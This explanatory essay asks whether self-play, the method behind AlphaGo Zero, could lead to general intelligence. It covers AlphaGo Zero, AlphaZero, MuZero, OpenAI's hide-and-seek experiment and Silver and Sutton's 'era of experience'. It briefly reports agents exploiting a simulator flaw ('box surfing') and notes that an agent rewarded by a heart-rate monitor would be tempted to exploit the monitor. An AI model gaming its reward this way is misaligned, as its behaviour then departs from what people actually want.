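# Can self-play produce general intelligence, as it produced mastery of Go?

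## How self-play mastered Go

Self-play trains a computer program by using copies or earlier versions of it to supply its opponents, its partners or the problems it has to solve. Researchers have used it on board games since the 1950s. It drew wide attention in October 2017, when DeepMind, Google's artificial intelligence laboratory, announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that played Go. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to control more of the board. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had begun by studying human games. AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and played only against itself, and after forty days it was the strongest Go program of its time.

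People have built up knowledge of Go over thousands of years, and the program recovered much of it in days without access to any of it. In *AlphaGo Zero*, a post on DeepMind's website announcing the result, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques might work on "other structured problems", such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. Those tasks are fairly well defined. The result also raises the much larger question of whether a program that learns from its own play, with no human record, could arrive at general intelligence, meaning the ability to learn and solve problems across many unfamiliar domains.

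### Learning from a win or a loss

AlphaGo Zero uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward, a number that measures how well things went. In supervised learning, the more common method, a teacher instead provides the correct answer for every example. In Go, the program receives only one reward, +1 for a win or −1 for a loss, at the end of a long series of moves, some good and some blunders. This makes it hard to divide the credit or blame for the result among all the moves that led to it, a problem that Tesauro (1995) calls "temporal credit assignment" in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon*.

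Programs that master Go through self-play combine a policy, a value function and tree search. A policy is the rule the program uses to choose its next action. A value function estimates how well things will turn out from a given position, so the program can judge the position without playing the game to the end. In tree search, the program explores possible sequences of moves and replies, which branch like a tree, before it chooses a move. In modern systems the policy and the value function are usually neural networks, which are large formulas with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve.

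A good value function makes deep search unnecessary. Human experts wrote tolerable ones for chess by hand, with points for pieces, pawn structure and king safety, but nobody could do this for Go. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and reinforcement learning, the game was too subtle for scientists to find rules of thumb that worked, so the knowledge had to come from machine learning, first on databases of human games and later through self-play.

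### The loop

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues published the algorithm, a cycle with few parts, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (*Nature*, October 2017).

A single neural network takes as input where the stones are now, where they were in the previous seven positions, and whose turn it is. It outputs a policy, which is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. It also outputs a value between −1 and +1, which estimates whether the player to move will win. The network's weights are random at the start, so both outputs are useless at first.

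The program does not simply play the move that the network favours. It first runs a tree search of 1,600 simulations. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down the tree, choosing at every step the move with the highest sum Q + U. Q is the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached after that move. U is a bonus for moves that the network likes and that the search has so far neglected:

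U = c × P × √(visits to all moves) / (1 + visits to this move)

Here P is the probability that the network gave the move, and c is a constant that controls how much the search explores. When the walk reaches a position not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it once, and that value enters the average Q of every move on the path. After 1,600 rounds, the search has visited some moves far more often than others. These visit counts, converted to fractions, form a new set of probabilities, π.

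For the first thirty moves, the program picks each move at random in proportion to the search probabilities π, which keeps the games varied. After that, it plays the move its search visited most. It also adds random noise to the network's probabilities at the root of the tree so that the search can try any legal move. When the game ends, the program determines the winner by the rules of Go. It then stores every position with two labels: π, and z, which is +1 if the player to move in that position went on to win and −1 if not.

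Training adjusts the weights so that the network's own outputs come closer to these labels. The quantity to reduce, the loss, is

l = (z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the result z and the network's predicted value v. The second, the cross-entropy, sums over all moves and is large when the network gave low probability p to moves that the search favoured. The third is the sum of the squares of all the weights θ, multiplied by a small constant (0.0001, unrelated to the c in the search). Adding this term is a standard way to keep the network from memorising individual games.

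After every 1,000 training steps, the program tests the new network in 400 games against the best one so far. If the new network wins more than 55% of them, it replaces the old one and generates the next batch of 25,000 games.

The cycle improves play because the search usually finds better moves than the network would alone. The network then learns to predict immediately what previously took 1,600 simulations to find, and the next search starts from that better prediction. At the very start, the network's estimates are noise, so the only reliable information is the winner of each finished game. All later skill depends on that signal, so the loop needs a verifier, something that decides without a human whether an answer is right, as the rules do in Go.

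### One position in numbers

Suppose a position has just three legal moves, A, B and C. The network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and estimates the value of the position at 0.2, a slight advantage. This invented example uses a search constant of 1 and leaves out the random noise.

After 100 simulations, moves A, B and C have been visited 50, 30 and 20 times, in proportion to the network's probabilities. A has led to even positions (average value 0.0), B to good ones (0.3) and C to bad ones (−0.2). The bonus U is about 0.10 for each move because the visits match the probabilities. Adding it to the average values gives totals of 0.10, 0.40 and −0.10, so the next simulation tries B. If the averages hold steady, the full 1,600 simulations are divided 64, 1,516 and 20. The search probabilities π are then roughly 0.04 for A, 0.95 for B and 0.01 for C, even though the network gave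 A the highest probability.

The program plays B and eventually wins, so z is +1. The value term of the loss is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. The cross-entropy, using natural logarithms, is 1.19, nearly all of it because the network gave only 0.3 to a move whose target probability was 0.95. Without the third term, the loss is 1.83. Training on this and similar positions might shift the network's probabilities to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 and its value to 0.4, which would reduce the loss to 0.92. The next search would then start with B as the most probable move and could spend its simulations on the moves that follow it.

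If the program had lost the game through a later mistake, the value term would have been (−1 − 0.2)² = 1.44 and would have pushed the estimate down, even though B was still the right move, so a single result is poor evidence about a single position. Such accidents average out over millions of games, which is one reason the method needs so many.

### What the program achieved

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice from scratch. The first run lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games, with roughly 0.4 seconds of search per move. After 36 hours the program had overtaken AlphaGo Lee, the version that beat the Korean champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016 and had taken months to train. After 72 hours Silver and colleagues had the two programs play each other under the same conditions as the Seoul match, with two hours per side. AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0, running on one machine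 with four TPUs (Google's chips for neural networks), while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

The second run used a network twice as deep and played 29 million games over about forty days. This version beat AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. Master had won all 60 games it played online against leading professionals in January 2017. The Elo ratings below come from a tournament among the programs at five seconds a move. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four.

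| Program | Start of training | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan (2015) | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (2016) | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master (January 2017) | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 days | Random weights | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |
| The same network without search | Random weights | | 3,055 |

Without searching ahead, the finished network (last row) is still almost as strong as the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015. Searching ahead adds more than 2,100 points, but it works only because the program can compute exactly what the board will look like after any move.

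AlphaGo Zero improved on its predecessors in network design as well as in self-play. When Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same fixed set of games, switching to a more modern type of network added over 600 Elo points, and merging the policy and value networks into one added around 600 more. Some of AlphaGo Zero's advantage therefore came from better engineering, which would also have helped a program trained on human games.

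To isolate the effect of human data, the team took the network design of the three-day run and trained it to predict human moves, using amateur games from an online Go server. On a separate set of professional games, this network's first choice matched the professional's move in 54.3% of positions, compared with 49.0% for the self-taught network. Yet the self-taught player was beating the human-trained one within its first 24 hours of training, and it finished far ahead. Silver and colleagues took this combination of weaker prediction and stronger play as a hint that its strategy differed in kind from the human one. Their paper is inconsistent about which network better predicted the winners of the professional games. The main text gives the advantage to the human-trained network, but the table of errors gives it to the self-taught one (0.177 against 0.207, where lower is better).

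The human-trained network in this test only imitated human play and never improved through self-play. AlphaGo Master started from human games, then improved by self-play with the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, and still lost to it. That match is weaker evidence against human data than it appears from the score, because Master also used hand-designed board features and other older components. The implications for subjects other than Go are disputed.

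After three hours of self-play, AlphaGo Zero grabbed stones greedily, as human beginners do. By 19 hours it had learned fundamentals such as which groups of stones can survive and how influence differs from territory. It found corner sequences that professionals use, played them for a while, and then dropped some in favour of previously unknown variations. It understood ladders, which are chains of forced captures that can run across the whole board, only late in training, although human players learn about them in their first lessons.

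### Sixty years of self-play

Self-play is decades older than the hardware that mastered Go. Arthur Samuel of IBM used it in the 1950s when he taught a computer to play checkers. In *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* (1959), he reported that the program learned to play better than he did in 8 or 10 hours of machine time. One of his methods split the program into two players, Alpha and Beta. Alpha scored positions with a weighted sum of features, and after each move it adjusted the weights to bring its score for a position closer to the score produced by looking ahead. Beta kept its weights fixed during each game. If Alpha won, Beta received Alpha's scoring system. If Alpha lost three times, the program changed Alpha's weights drastically so that it wouldn't stay stuck. Much of AlphaGo Zero's design is similar, since it also trained a player towards the results of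 its own look-ahead and required a new version to beat the current one before replacing it.

However, Samuel supplied a good deal by hand. The program chose 16 features at a time from a list of 38 that he had written, because he knew of no satisfactory way to have it invent its own. He also fixed the sign of the most important feature, the advantage in pieces, remarking that if the sign were reversed, the program would get better and better at giving its pieces away. He thought that training a randomly connected network by reward and punishment should lead to general-purpose learning machines, but that this was far beyond the computers of his day. His own method worked, but each new application required reprogramming. In 1967, Samuel conceded in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that a later version of the program still could not outplay the masters.

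Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon, a neural network from the early 1990s, learned backgammon by playing against itself. It started from random weights and chose the moves for both sides. After each move it shifted its earlier predictions of the result towards its latest one, and at the end of the game it shifted them towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, with only the raw position of the checkers as input, it reached a strong intermediate level. This was about equal to Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert games and used hand-designed features. Tesauro then improved TD-Gammon by adding those features. A later version lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point, and its analysis led human experts to change how they play certain opening rolls.

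Tesauro suspected that the dice had helped, because they force a self-playing program into positions it would not have chosen. In a game without chance, a program could settle into a narrow range of play and develop a bad strategy that seems sound only because its opponent uses it too. Researchers had seen such failures in checkers and Go, and he predicted that these games would need an artificial source of variety. AlphaGo Zero's random choice of early moves and its added noise provide that variety. Attempts to learn Go by self-play before AlphaGo Zero had reached only a weak amateur level.

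DeepMind therefore began the first AlphaGo by training its policy network to predict the moves of human experts. It then refined the network by reinforcement learning and trained a second network to predict the winner when the policy played itself. Developers train today's language models in a similar order, first pretraining them to predict a very large body of mostly human text and then applying reinforcement learning. AlphaGo Zero omitted both the training on human moves and the hand-designed features.

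Two months later DeepMind removed most of what was still specific to Go. In AlphaZero, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, applied one algorithm with nearly identical settings to Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which captured pieces return to the board on the captor's side. They dropped a trick that exploited the symmetry of the Go board, allowed for draws, and updated one network continually where AlphaGo Zero had waited for a new champion. The results, in matches of 100 games at a minute a move, were these:

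| Game | Training | Self-play games | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 9 hours | 44 million | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | 12 hours | 24 million | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | 34 hours | 21 million | AlphaGo Zero, 3 days | 60 | 0 | 40 |

Stockfish and Elmo were champion chess and shogi programs, respectively. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero 80,000, so the network's evaluation of positions was making up for a much smaller search. The training times were short partly because DeepMind could afford to run 5,000 TPUs to generate the games.

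*Learning to Play* credits AlphaZero as the first demonstration that a game program can be both general and strong. The algorithm was general, but Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and the Go network used nothing the chess network had learned.

AlphaZero's search used the rules of the game to work out the consequences of every imagined move. MuZero, introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019), learned a model to use instead. One part of its network converts what it observes into an internal state. A second takes that state and an imagined move and produces the next state and any immediate reward. A third produces a policy and a value from each state. The internal states need not resemble a board, because the network is trained only to predict rewards, values and good moves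 from them. MuZero searched with this learned model and matched AlphaZero at Go, chess and shogi. It also set a new record for average performance on 57 Atari video games.

In Go, the learned model held up even when the search ran for ten seconds, a hundred times longer than in training. On the Atari games, extra search helped much less and stopped improving play at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest this may be because the model was less accurate there. MuZero could plan without knowing the rules, but it still needed the real game to apply them, respond to each move it actually made and report the score. For Atari, this took 20 billion frames of play. Most of those games have no opponent, so MuZero used the same combination of learning and search on them without self-play.

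### What Go supplied for free

By 2019, DeepMind had removed human games, hand-made features and the use of rules in planning from its programs. But the programs still learned in the same setting, which was unusually favorable.

- The rules are exact. Samuel gave this as a reason for studying games at all, and noted that many problems of economic importance lack it. Even Go needed some tidying: human scoring is not well defined when a game stops before the players have settled their borders, so DeepMind trained with a stricter version made for computers.
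- A perfect simulator costs almost nothing. The three-day run averaged about nineteen complete games a second, and AlphaZero's chess run more than 1,300. Tesauro warned in 1995 that this advantage might vanish outside games. A program that learns to trade shares may have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from.
- Every game has a clear winner, which any computer can determine. Without that there is no z in the loss, and the whole loop has nothing to start from.
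- Both players see everything. Silver and colleagues describe their approach as most directly applicable to games of perfect information, and MuZero's designers did not directly address games such as poker, where players hide their cards.
- The opponent is always of equal strength. A beginner who plays only masters loses every game and learns little, and a master gains nothing from beginners. A program that plays itself always has a well-matched rival, and the rival improves as it does. Researchers call such a sequence of tasks, which grows harder by itself, an automatic curriculum. In Go it works partly because the game is two-player and zero-sum, meaning that one side's gain is exactly the other's loss; whether it survives elsewhere is a separate matter.

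Much of life offers none of these. Views on whether self-play could still lead to general intelligence fall roughly into four camps. The first holds that it could, given a rich enough setting and enough computation, and that human knowledge is at most a shortcut. The second holds that a general mind needs a foundation of facts and rules that people must write in by hand. The third holds that human intelligence rests on cumulative culture, knowledge that each generation inherits and improves until it exceeds what anyone could invent alone, and that a program that learns only by playing itself inherits none of this knowledge. The fourth holds that a program should first learn from the human record, through pretraining, and then practise.

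## The case that self-play is enough

On 12 June 2017, four months before DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, Ilya Sutskever emailed a progress report to his OpenAI colleagues Greg Brockman and Elon Musk. Sutskever, a founder of OpenAI and later its chief scientist, called self-play "a key path to AGI" (artificial general intelligence) in one of the report's headings. OpenAI (2024) published the email in *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit*, a reply to Musk's lawsuit against the company.

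Sutskever argued that when several agents (programs that act in an environment) are put together, they face a challenge of the right level, however clever or stupid they are, because they challenge each other. This is true of children, and would be true of superintelligences. An agent can get ahead only by outsmarting rivals that are also improving, so the pressure towards intelligence has no upper limit. He added that a competitive game can have simple rules and still have an immensely complex best strategy. A designer therefore gets a great deal of skill from a few rules, which he called getting "something out of nothing".

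In a second email, on 12 July, Sutskever wrote that in as little as four years computers might be fast enough for an overnight experiment to produce AGI, given the right algorithm. He expected researchers to find that algorithm within two to four more years of experiments in a competitive simulation with many agents, which works out at 2023 to 2025. He also expected robotics to be completely solved within three years, but it wasn't. In the same email he listed key ideas that were still missing, including how a system could use its understanding of one thing to learn another, so even he expected self-play to need further discoveries.

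The full case for self-play rests on four claims:

1. Rivals that learn provide each other with an endless supply of harder tasks.
2. Evolution produced human minds through competition, with no teacher.
3. In a rich enough world, earning even a simple reward requires every ability that people associate with intelligence.
4. A program that learns from human data cannot get far beyond what humans already know.

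If all four claims are true, human knowledge is at best a shortcut and may eventually hold a program back. But the claims come from different people, some of whom would not accept that self-play alone is enough.

### Rivals as teachers

Researchers also call an automatic curriculum an autocurriculum, a term that Joel Leibo and colleagues used in a 2019 manifesto on multi-agent research. Some arithmetic shows why an equal opponent is so useful. If a learner wins with probability p, the average information in one result, measured in bits, is

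H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Against an equal opponent, a learner wins half its games, and each result provides one bit of information. Against a master whom the learner beats once in a hundred games, each result provides about 0.08 bits on average, because the learner could have predicted the usual loss. A program that plays copies of itself keeps winning about half its games however strong it becomes, so each game still provides about one bit.

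An even match does not guarantee progress if both players share a blind spot, as Tesauro had warned. OpenAI had this problem with its program for Dota 2, a competitive video game. By July 2017 the program had beaten a player ranked in the top 30 in North America at the one-against-one version. People could still beat it by "playing weirdly", Sutskever told Musk, presumably because the copies it trained against never played that way. He added that every extra day of training made it harder to exploit. In August it beat the world's best one-against-one players.

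### Hide-and-seek

OpenAI's most thorough test of the idea used hide-and-seek. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues put one to three hiders and one to three seekers into a physics simulator with randomly placed walls and rooms, three to nine movable boxes and two ramps. Each game lasts 240 time steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 40%, which gives the hiders time to prepare. After that, the hiders receive +1 when all of them are out of sight and −1 when a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers receive the opposite. An agent that strays too far outside the play area loses 10 points. Agents can move, grab objects and lock them in place so that only their own team can unlock them, but they earn nothing for touching boxes or ramps.

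Each of these agents chooses its actions with a policy network that receives only what the agent can sense, and unlike AlphaGo Zero, it does not search ahead. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization, makes an action more likely if it led to a better result than the value function predicted. The value function has access to the whole scene, but it is used only in training. All the agents share one set of weights, so every game is between copies of the same network.

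Six stages of strategy emerged, each a response to the one before:

| Stage | New strategy | Games played so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Seekers chase and hiders run away | From the start |
| 2 | Hiders build forts from boxes and walls and lock them | About 25 million |
| 3 | Seekers move ramps to the fort and jump in | About 100 million |
| 4 | Hiders take the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them | About 110 million |
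| 5 | Seekers "surf" to the fort on top of a box | About 380 million |
| 6 | Hiders lock all the boxes before building | Later |

The researchers had expected the fourth stage to be the last, but seekers then learned to surf. A seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, uses the ramp to climb onto the box and rides the box to the fort. This works only because the simulator lets an agent push itself along even when it is not touching the ground, so the box it is gripping moves too. Agents also learned to share work. Compared with a lone hider, teams of two locked 25% more boxes during the preparation time, and teams of three locked 36% more.

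This is good evidence for the first claim. Nobody designed the sequence of tasks, and competition produced tool use from a reward based only on who could see whom. Baker and colleagues also tried the main alternative, intrinsic motivation, which rewards an agent for exploring. One version rewards the agent for reaching situations it has rarely been in. That agent moved boxes a good deal when the researchers defined a situation only by the boxes' positions, but much less when they included rotation, speed and everything else. A designer would have to choose which kinds of novelty to reward, and competition makes that choice unnecessary.

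The sequence was also easy to disrupt. With less random variation in the layout, fewer stages appeared. Lowering the minimum number of long boxes, or giving each agent its own lock in place of a team lock, could greatly increase the number of games needed. Training on small batches of data never succeeded. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that this world has a limited range of strategies and would probably not produce a seventh stage. Sutskever's pressure towards intelligence "without bound" therefore depends on the world as much as on the rivals, because agents that have learned every useful strategy a world allows can stay perfectly matched and learn nothing more.

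To find out what the agents had learned beyond the game, the researchers gave them five new tests with the same kinds of objects and the same controls. They compared these agents with agents trained from scratch and agents first trained by the exploration method.

| Test | What the agent must do | Effect of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and go back to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
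| Sequential lock | Lock four boxes in an order it has to discover | Slightly better than both |
| Construction from blueprint | Put a box on each marked site | Slightly better than both |
| Object counting | Watch boxes slide behind a wall and keep track of how many went each way | Slightly worse than exploration |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final result as training from scratch, but slower |

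The shelter result is the most damaging. Agents that had built forts over hundreds of millions of games learned to build a shelter slightly more slowly than agents that had never built anything. Baker and colleagues think that the network's skills were too entangled to reuse, and that the gains on the other tests came from reusing ways of perceiving the scene. Their follow-up measurements fit this explanation. The agents' memory, measured in navigation tests, improved as they advanced through the stages, but their skill at handling objects in new tasks was unrelated to their progress. Most of the tests used only three training runs, so small differences are weak evidence either way. But if self-play were a path to general intelligence, it should have produced large differences in tasks this close to the original game, and it did not.

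### What evolution shows

Defenders of self-play can answer that evolution has already produced general intelligence this way. Baker and colleagues attribute the complexity of life to competition between organisms, in which each successful new strategy changes the problem that competing organisms have to solve.

Sutskever gave a more specific version in a 2017 talk at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, which the forum post *An observation on self-play* describes. He argued that once early humans lived in complex groups, other humans threatened their survival more than lions did. Slightly more intelligence helped a person to rise in the tribe or stay at the top, so each gain put pressure on everyone else, and the result was an "intelligence explosion on a biological timescale". He returned to the subject at NeurIPS in 2024 with a chart of brain size against body size, on which the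 line for humans and their extinct relatives has a different slope from the line for other animals. Sutskever joked that at least one scientific paper supported the theory, and the post describes the scientific consensus on it as "half-hearted at best".

Even if he is right, evolution involved much more than self-play. The ancestors who began this race already had eyes, hands, memory and a brain that could learn. These had evolved over a far longer period, in which food, disease and climate mattered as well as rivals. The ancestors also competed in the physical world, which nobody had to program. So evolution shows that minds can arise without a teacher, but it is weak evidence that copies competing in a simple simulation would produce a mind.

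It is also unclear how likely evolution was to produce intelligence. We can infer little from its success on Earth, because any species that asks how intelligence arose must live on a planet where it did, even if the same process fails on almost every other planet.

### Whether reward is enough

The fullest statement of the third claim is *Reward is Enough* (2021), by David Silver (who led the AlphaGo work), Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities can emerge from maximising reward, because even a simple goal may require a wide variety of skills in a complex environment. For example, a program might run a shop and receive only the monthly profit as its reward. To do really well, it would have to count, predict what customers want, negotiate with suppliers and remember who pays late, although nobody rewarded these skills separately.

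The example also exposes a weakness, because it shows what a program would need to be able to do to earn a very high reward, but not whether a program that starts with random behaviour could ever learn to do it. In Go, a random player facing its own copy wins about half the time, so it gets useful information from the first game. A random shopkeeper learns very little, because it goes bankrupt every time.

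Another reason the hypothesis supports self-play less than it appears to is that a program could confirm it by learning a great deal from humans. Silver and Sutton note in a later essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that the environment may contain people and that the reward may come from human feedback.

Reinforcement learning usually starts from the "reward hypothesis", that any goal can be treated as the maximisation of a reward signal. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) lists this among the assumptions the field should re-examine, along with treating learning as finding the solution to a task rather than as continual adaptation. If some goals do not reduce to a single number, reward might still produce a capable program, but designers could not rely on it to specify what they want the program to do.

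### The era of experience

In their April 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton make the fullest case for the fourth claim, that human data limits what a program can learn. They accept that language models trained on human text have become remarkably general. But they argue that imitation gives competence and is unlikely to give superhuman ability in important subjects, because new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from human data. They also say that high-quality data is running out and that progress from human data alone is "demonstrably slowing", though they give no measurements for this.

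The best argument from supporters of self-play is historical. An agent trained on human reasoning 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events as the work of spirits. One trained 1,000 years ago might have explained them as acts of God, and one trained 300 years ago might have used Newton's mechanics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world, which an agent that only imitates cannot do. But the people who made these advances also started from what earlier generations had written down, so the example does not support learning from scratch.

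Silver and Sutton divide the recent history of AI into three periods. In the "era of simulation", reinforcement learning mastered Go, chess, poker and StarCraft, but this success never extended to real-world problems. Simulators offered closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, whereas real problems are open-ended and success in them can mean many things at once, few of which anybody has defined. In the "era of human data", language models offered far more breadth, and most researchers gave up on learning from experience. Silver and Sutton think something was lost, because a program that imitates people does not discover its own strategies, as AlphaZero had. They expect the coming "era of experience" to combine the breadth of language models with AlphaZero's ability to discover strategies.

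Silver and Sutton want to change how agents gain experience and what rewards them. Most language models deal with one short conversation at a time and carry little or nothing over to the next. The agents they propose would keep learning from a single stream of experience lasting months or years, so they could accept a loss now for a gain much later. A health assistant, for instance, could follow a person's sleep and diet for many months and change its advice according to what had worked. The agents would also act on the world directly, by running programs, operating a telescope or controlling a robot arm in a laboratory.

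The agent's rewards would be "grounded", meaning that they measure what happened after it acted. Today a human expert often scores a model's answer before anyone has tried it, so the model can't discover a good idea that the expert fails to recognise. In the essay's example, an expert can read a recipe and guess whether the cake will be good, or someone can bake the cake, eat it and report how good it was. The second kind of feedback is grounded, even though it comes from a human, because it measures a consequence.

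Since no single measurement covers what people want, Silver and Sutton suggest using a second neural network to compute the reward. It takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment, and outputs one number. If the user asks to get fitter, the number might depend on heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user then says how satisfied they are, and this feedback changes which measurements the network uses. A small amount of human feedback can therefore guide a large amount of learning from the environment.

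The proposal replaces Go's exact verifier with a much looser one. The hide-and-seek agents exploited small errors in their simulator, and an agent that earns reward from a heart-rate monitor has a similar incentive to exploit the monitor. Silver and Sutton expect people to notice such problems and correct the reward step by step, but they concede that nothing guarantees a perfect match with what people want.

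### Experience without self-play

Most of what the essay recommends is learning from experience without self-play. Learning from experience means learning from the results of one's own actions. Self-play is the special case in which the challenge comes from copies of the learner. The health assistant learns from experience, but its challenges come from a human body. On most Atari games, MuZero's challenges likewise came from the game rather than from a copy of itself. The essay is easy to misread as an argument for self-play, partly because Silver is famous for AlphaGo Zero.

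A recent survey of reasoning models, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), separates the source of a program's reward from the source of its experience. A program may be rewarded without any human judge while still practising on problems that people wrote. Its experience is independent of people only when it generates or discovers that experience as it learns. AlphaGo Zero was independent in both respects, although people had written the rules of Go. According to the survey, each step away from human supervision also brings a new source of error.

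A health assistant that learned well from months of real data would support Silver and Sutton's programme, but it would be almost no evidence about self-play. Most of their programme could also continue if self-play failed outside games. Self-play in a simulator is extremely fast but confined to what the simulator contains, while learning from the real world avoids that limit but has to wait for events to happen. Silver and Sutton point out that a new drug still needs trials that nobody can finish overnight, and they count this delay as a possible safety benefit.

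### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since left DeepMind to test these ideas at his own London company, Ineffable Intelligence. It was formed in November 2025, and Silver became a director on 16 January 2026, according to company records that Fortune (2026) examined. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind pioneer David Silver departs to found AI startup* quotes the company's stated aim of building an "endlessly learning superintelligence that self-discovers the foundations of all knowledge". Silver regards large language models as fundamentally limited because they are built on human knowledge.

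David Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion. This was Europe's largest ever seed round (a startup's first major fundraising), according to Kahn's September report, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). The British government's Sovereign AI (2026) also invested, and describes the plan as building agents that discover new knowledge for themselves. In June the company chose Google Cloud to supply its computing, with Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*. Three of the six senior people Silver has since hired as "cofounders" worked with him on AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for StarCraft II.

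The company's stated method is reinforcement learning. The most explicit description comes from an interested party, the investment firm Sequoia, for which Huang and Lin write in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that the system will use no pretraining or imitation and will learn everything from motor skills upwards "in a world built to teach it". That goes further than the 2025 essay, which keeps a place for language models. None of these statements makes clear whether the company will use self-play. The company does not appear to have published any research results as of early October 2026, so for now it is evidence only of investors' confidence in Silver.

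### What it would cost

The obvious objection to repeating evolution is that evolution took billions of years. Hide-and-seek gives some idea of how much play even a small part of it would take. OpenAI's standard setup needed 132.3 million games, or 31.7 billion time steps, to reach the fourth stage. Its computers ran these in 34 hours, at about 260,000 steps a second. Surfing took about 380 million games. A person playing five-minute games day and night would need about 3,600 years to play that many.

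In his *UpperBound 25 talk notes*, the programmer John Carmack similarly recalls that some video games required billions of frames before a program came near human scores. He is forgiving about this, and compares the program to a newborn baby that opens its eyes and masters a game within a month. But he also thinks that learning many tasks efficiently over a lifetime in one environment is far from solved, and that no system can yet do some of the basic things that cats and dogs do.

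Defenders can fairly reply that evolution works by blind variation, while a training algorithm calculates how to adjust every weight, so training may need only a tiny fraction of the computation. The speed at which AlphaGo Zero learned Go supports this. However, nobody knows how much less computation training would need to produce general intelligence. Baker and colleagues suspect that their hide-and-seek agents needed so many games because the reward had no direct connection with the behaviour it eventually produced. That reward depended on visibility, which is at least closely related to using ramps. Winning a simple game is far less closely related to proving theorems or running a hospital, so learning those abilities could take much more computation.

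### A world that is rich enough

Faster computers would not help an agent that has already learned everything it can from its world. Hide-and-seek offered nothing new to learn after six stages, and Go, though much deeper, contains nothing about chemistry or other people. Somebody has to build a world with enough to learn from, and agents will learn to exploit errors in its construction, as they did with box surfing. DeepMind's XLand project later tried a far wider range of generated games.

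Sutton himself, who founded the company Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed, doubts that any simulator will be enough. Sequoia Capital's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed* summarises their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's understanding will always be approximate and need updating. They call synthetic data "a big mistake". If Sutton is right, a program that trains only against itself in an artificial world will master that world and still be unprepared for the real one. His view is in tension with Sequoia's description of Ineffable's plan, although a world "built to teach" could include real data.

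Some environments give feedback that is both fast and real. A computer can run code or check a formal proof in seconds, and the result is a fact about real software or real mathematics. Silver and Sutton draw much of their optimism from such cases, including AlphaProof, DeepMind's theorem-proving program, which began by learning from human proofs. But mathematics and code, like Go, have an exact verifier, which most real-world tasks lack.

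### Which skills competition rewards

Even in a richer world, competition would reward only what helps an agent beat its rival, such as planning, deception, negotiation and guessing what the other side will do next. It would reward an understanding of chemistry only if chemistry helped the agent win. Sutskever has reportedly come to a similar view. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he is said to have called the set of skills that self-play trains too narrow.

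Human rivalry did eventually reward knowledge of chemistry, in war and in trade, as a defender of self-play can point out, but the rivals already had language, tools and schools. A designer who wants the same effect has to arrange a contest in which such knowledge helps players win. Sutskever originally argued that self-play would produce complexity from simple rules. If the contest has to contain markets, laboratories and libraries before it produces a general mind, the rules are no longer simple, and designers have used much of the human knowledge that self-play was meant to do without to write them.

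## The case for building knowledge in by hand

Long before AlphaGo Zero, some researchers concluded that people should give a program human knowledge directly. The most committed was Douglas Lenat, a Stanford computer scientist who had built two programs that improved by working on their own ideas. Both made striking discoveries and then stalled. Lenat decided they had stalled because they knew too little, and in 1984 he began writing down the things everybody knows, by hand and in formal logic. He worked on this project, Cyc, until his death in 2023.

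### AM, the automated mathematician

Lenat learned early to distrust a good demonstration. In the 1970s he wrote a program called Beings, in which about a hundred pieces of code acted as experts and wrote software together. According to *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (Johnson, 1984), Beings reproduced a well-known program from another researcher's thesis but could do nothing else, because Lenat had given each expert only the few facts that task required.

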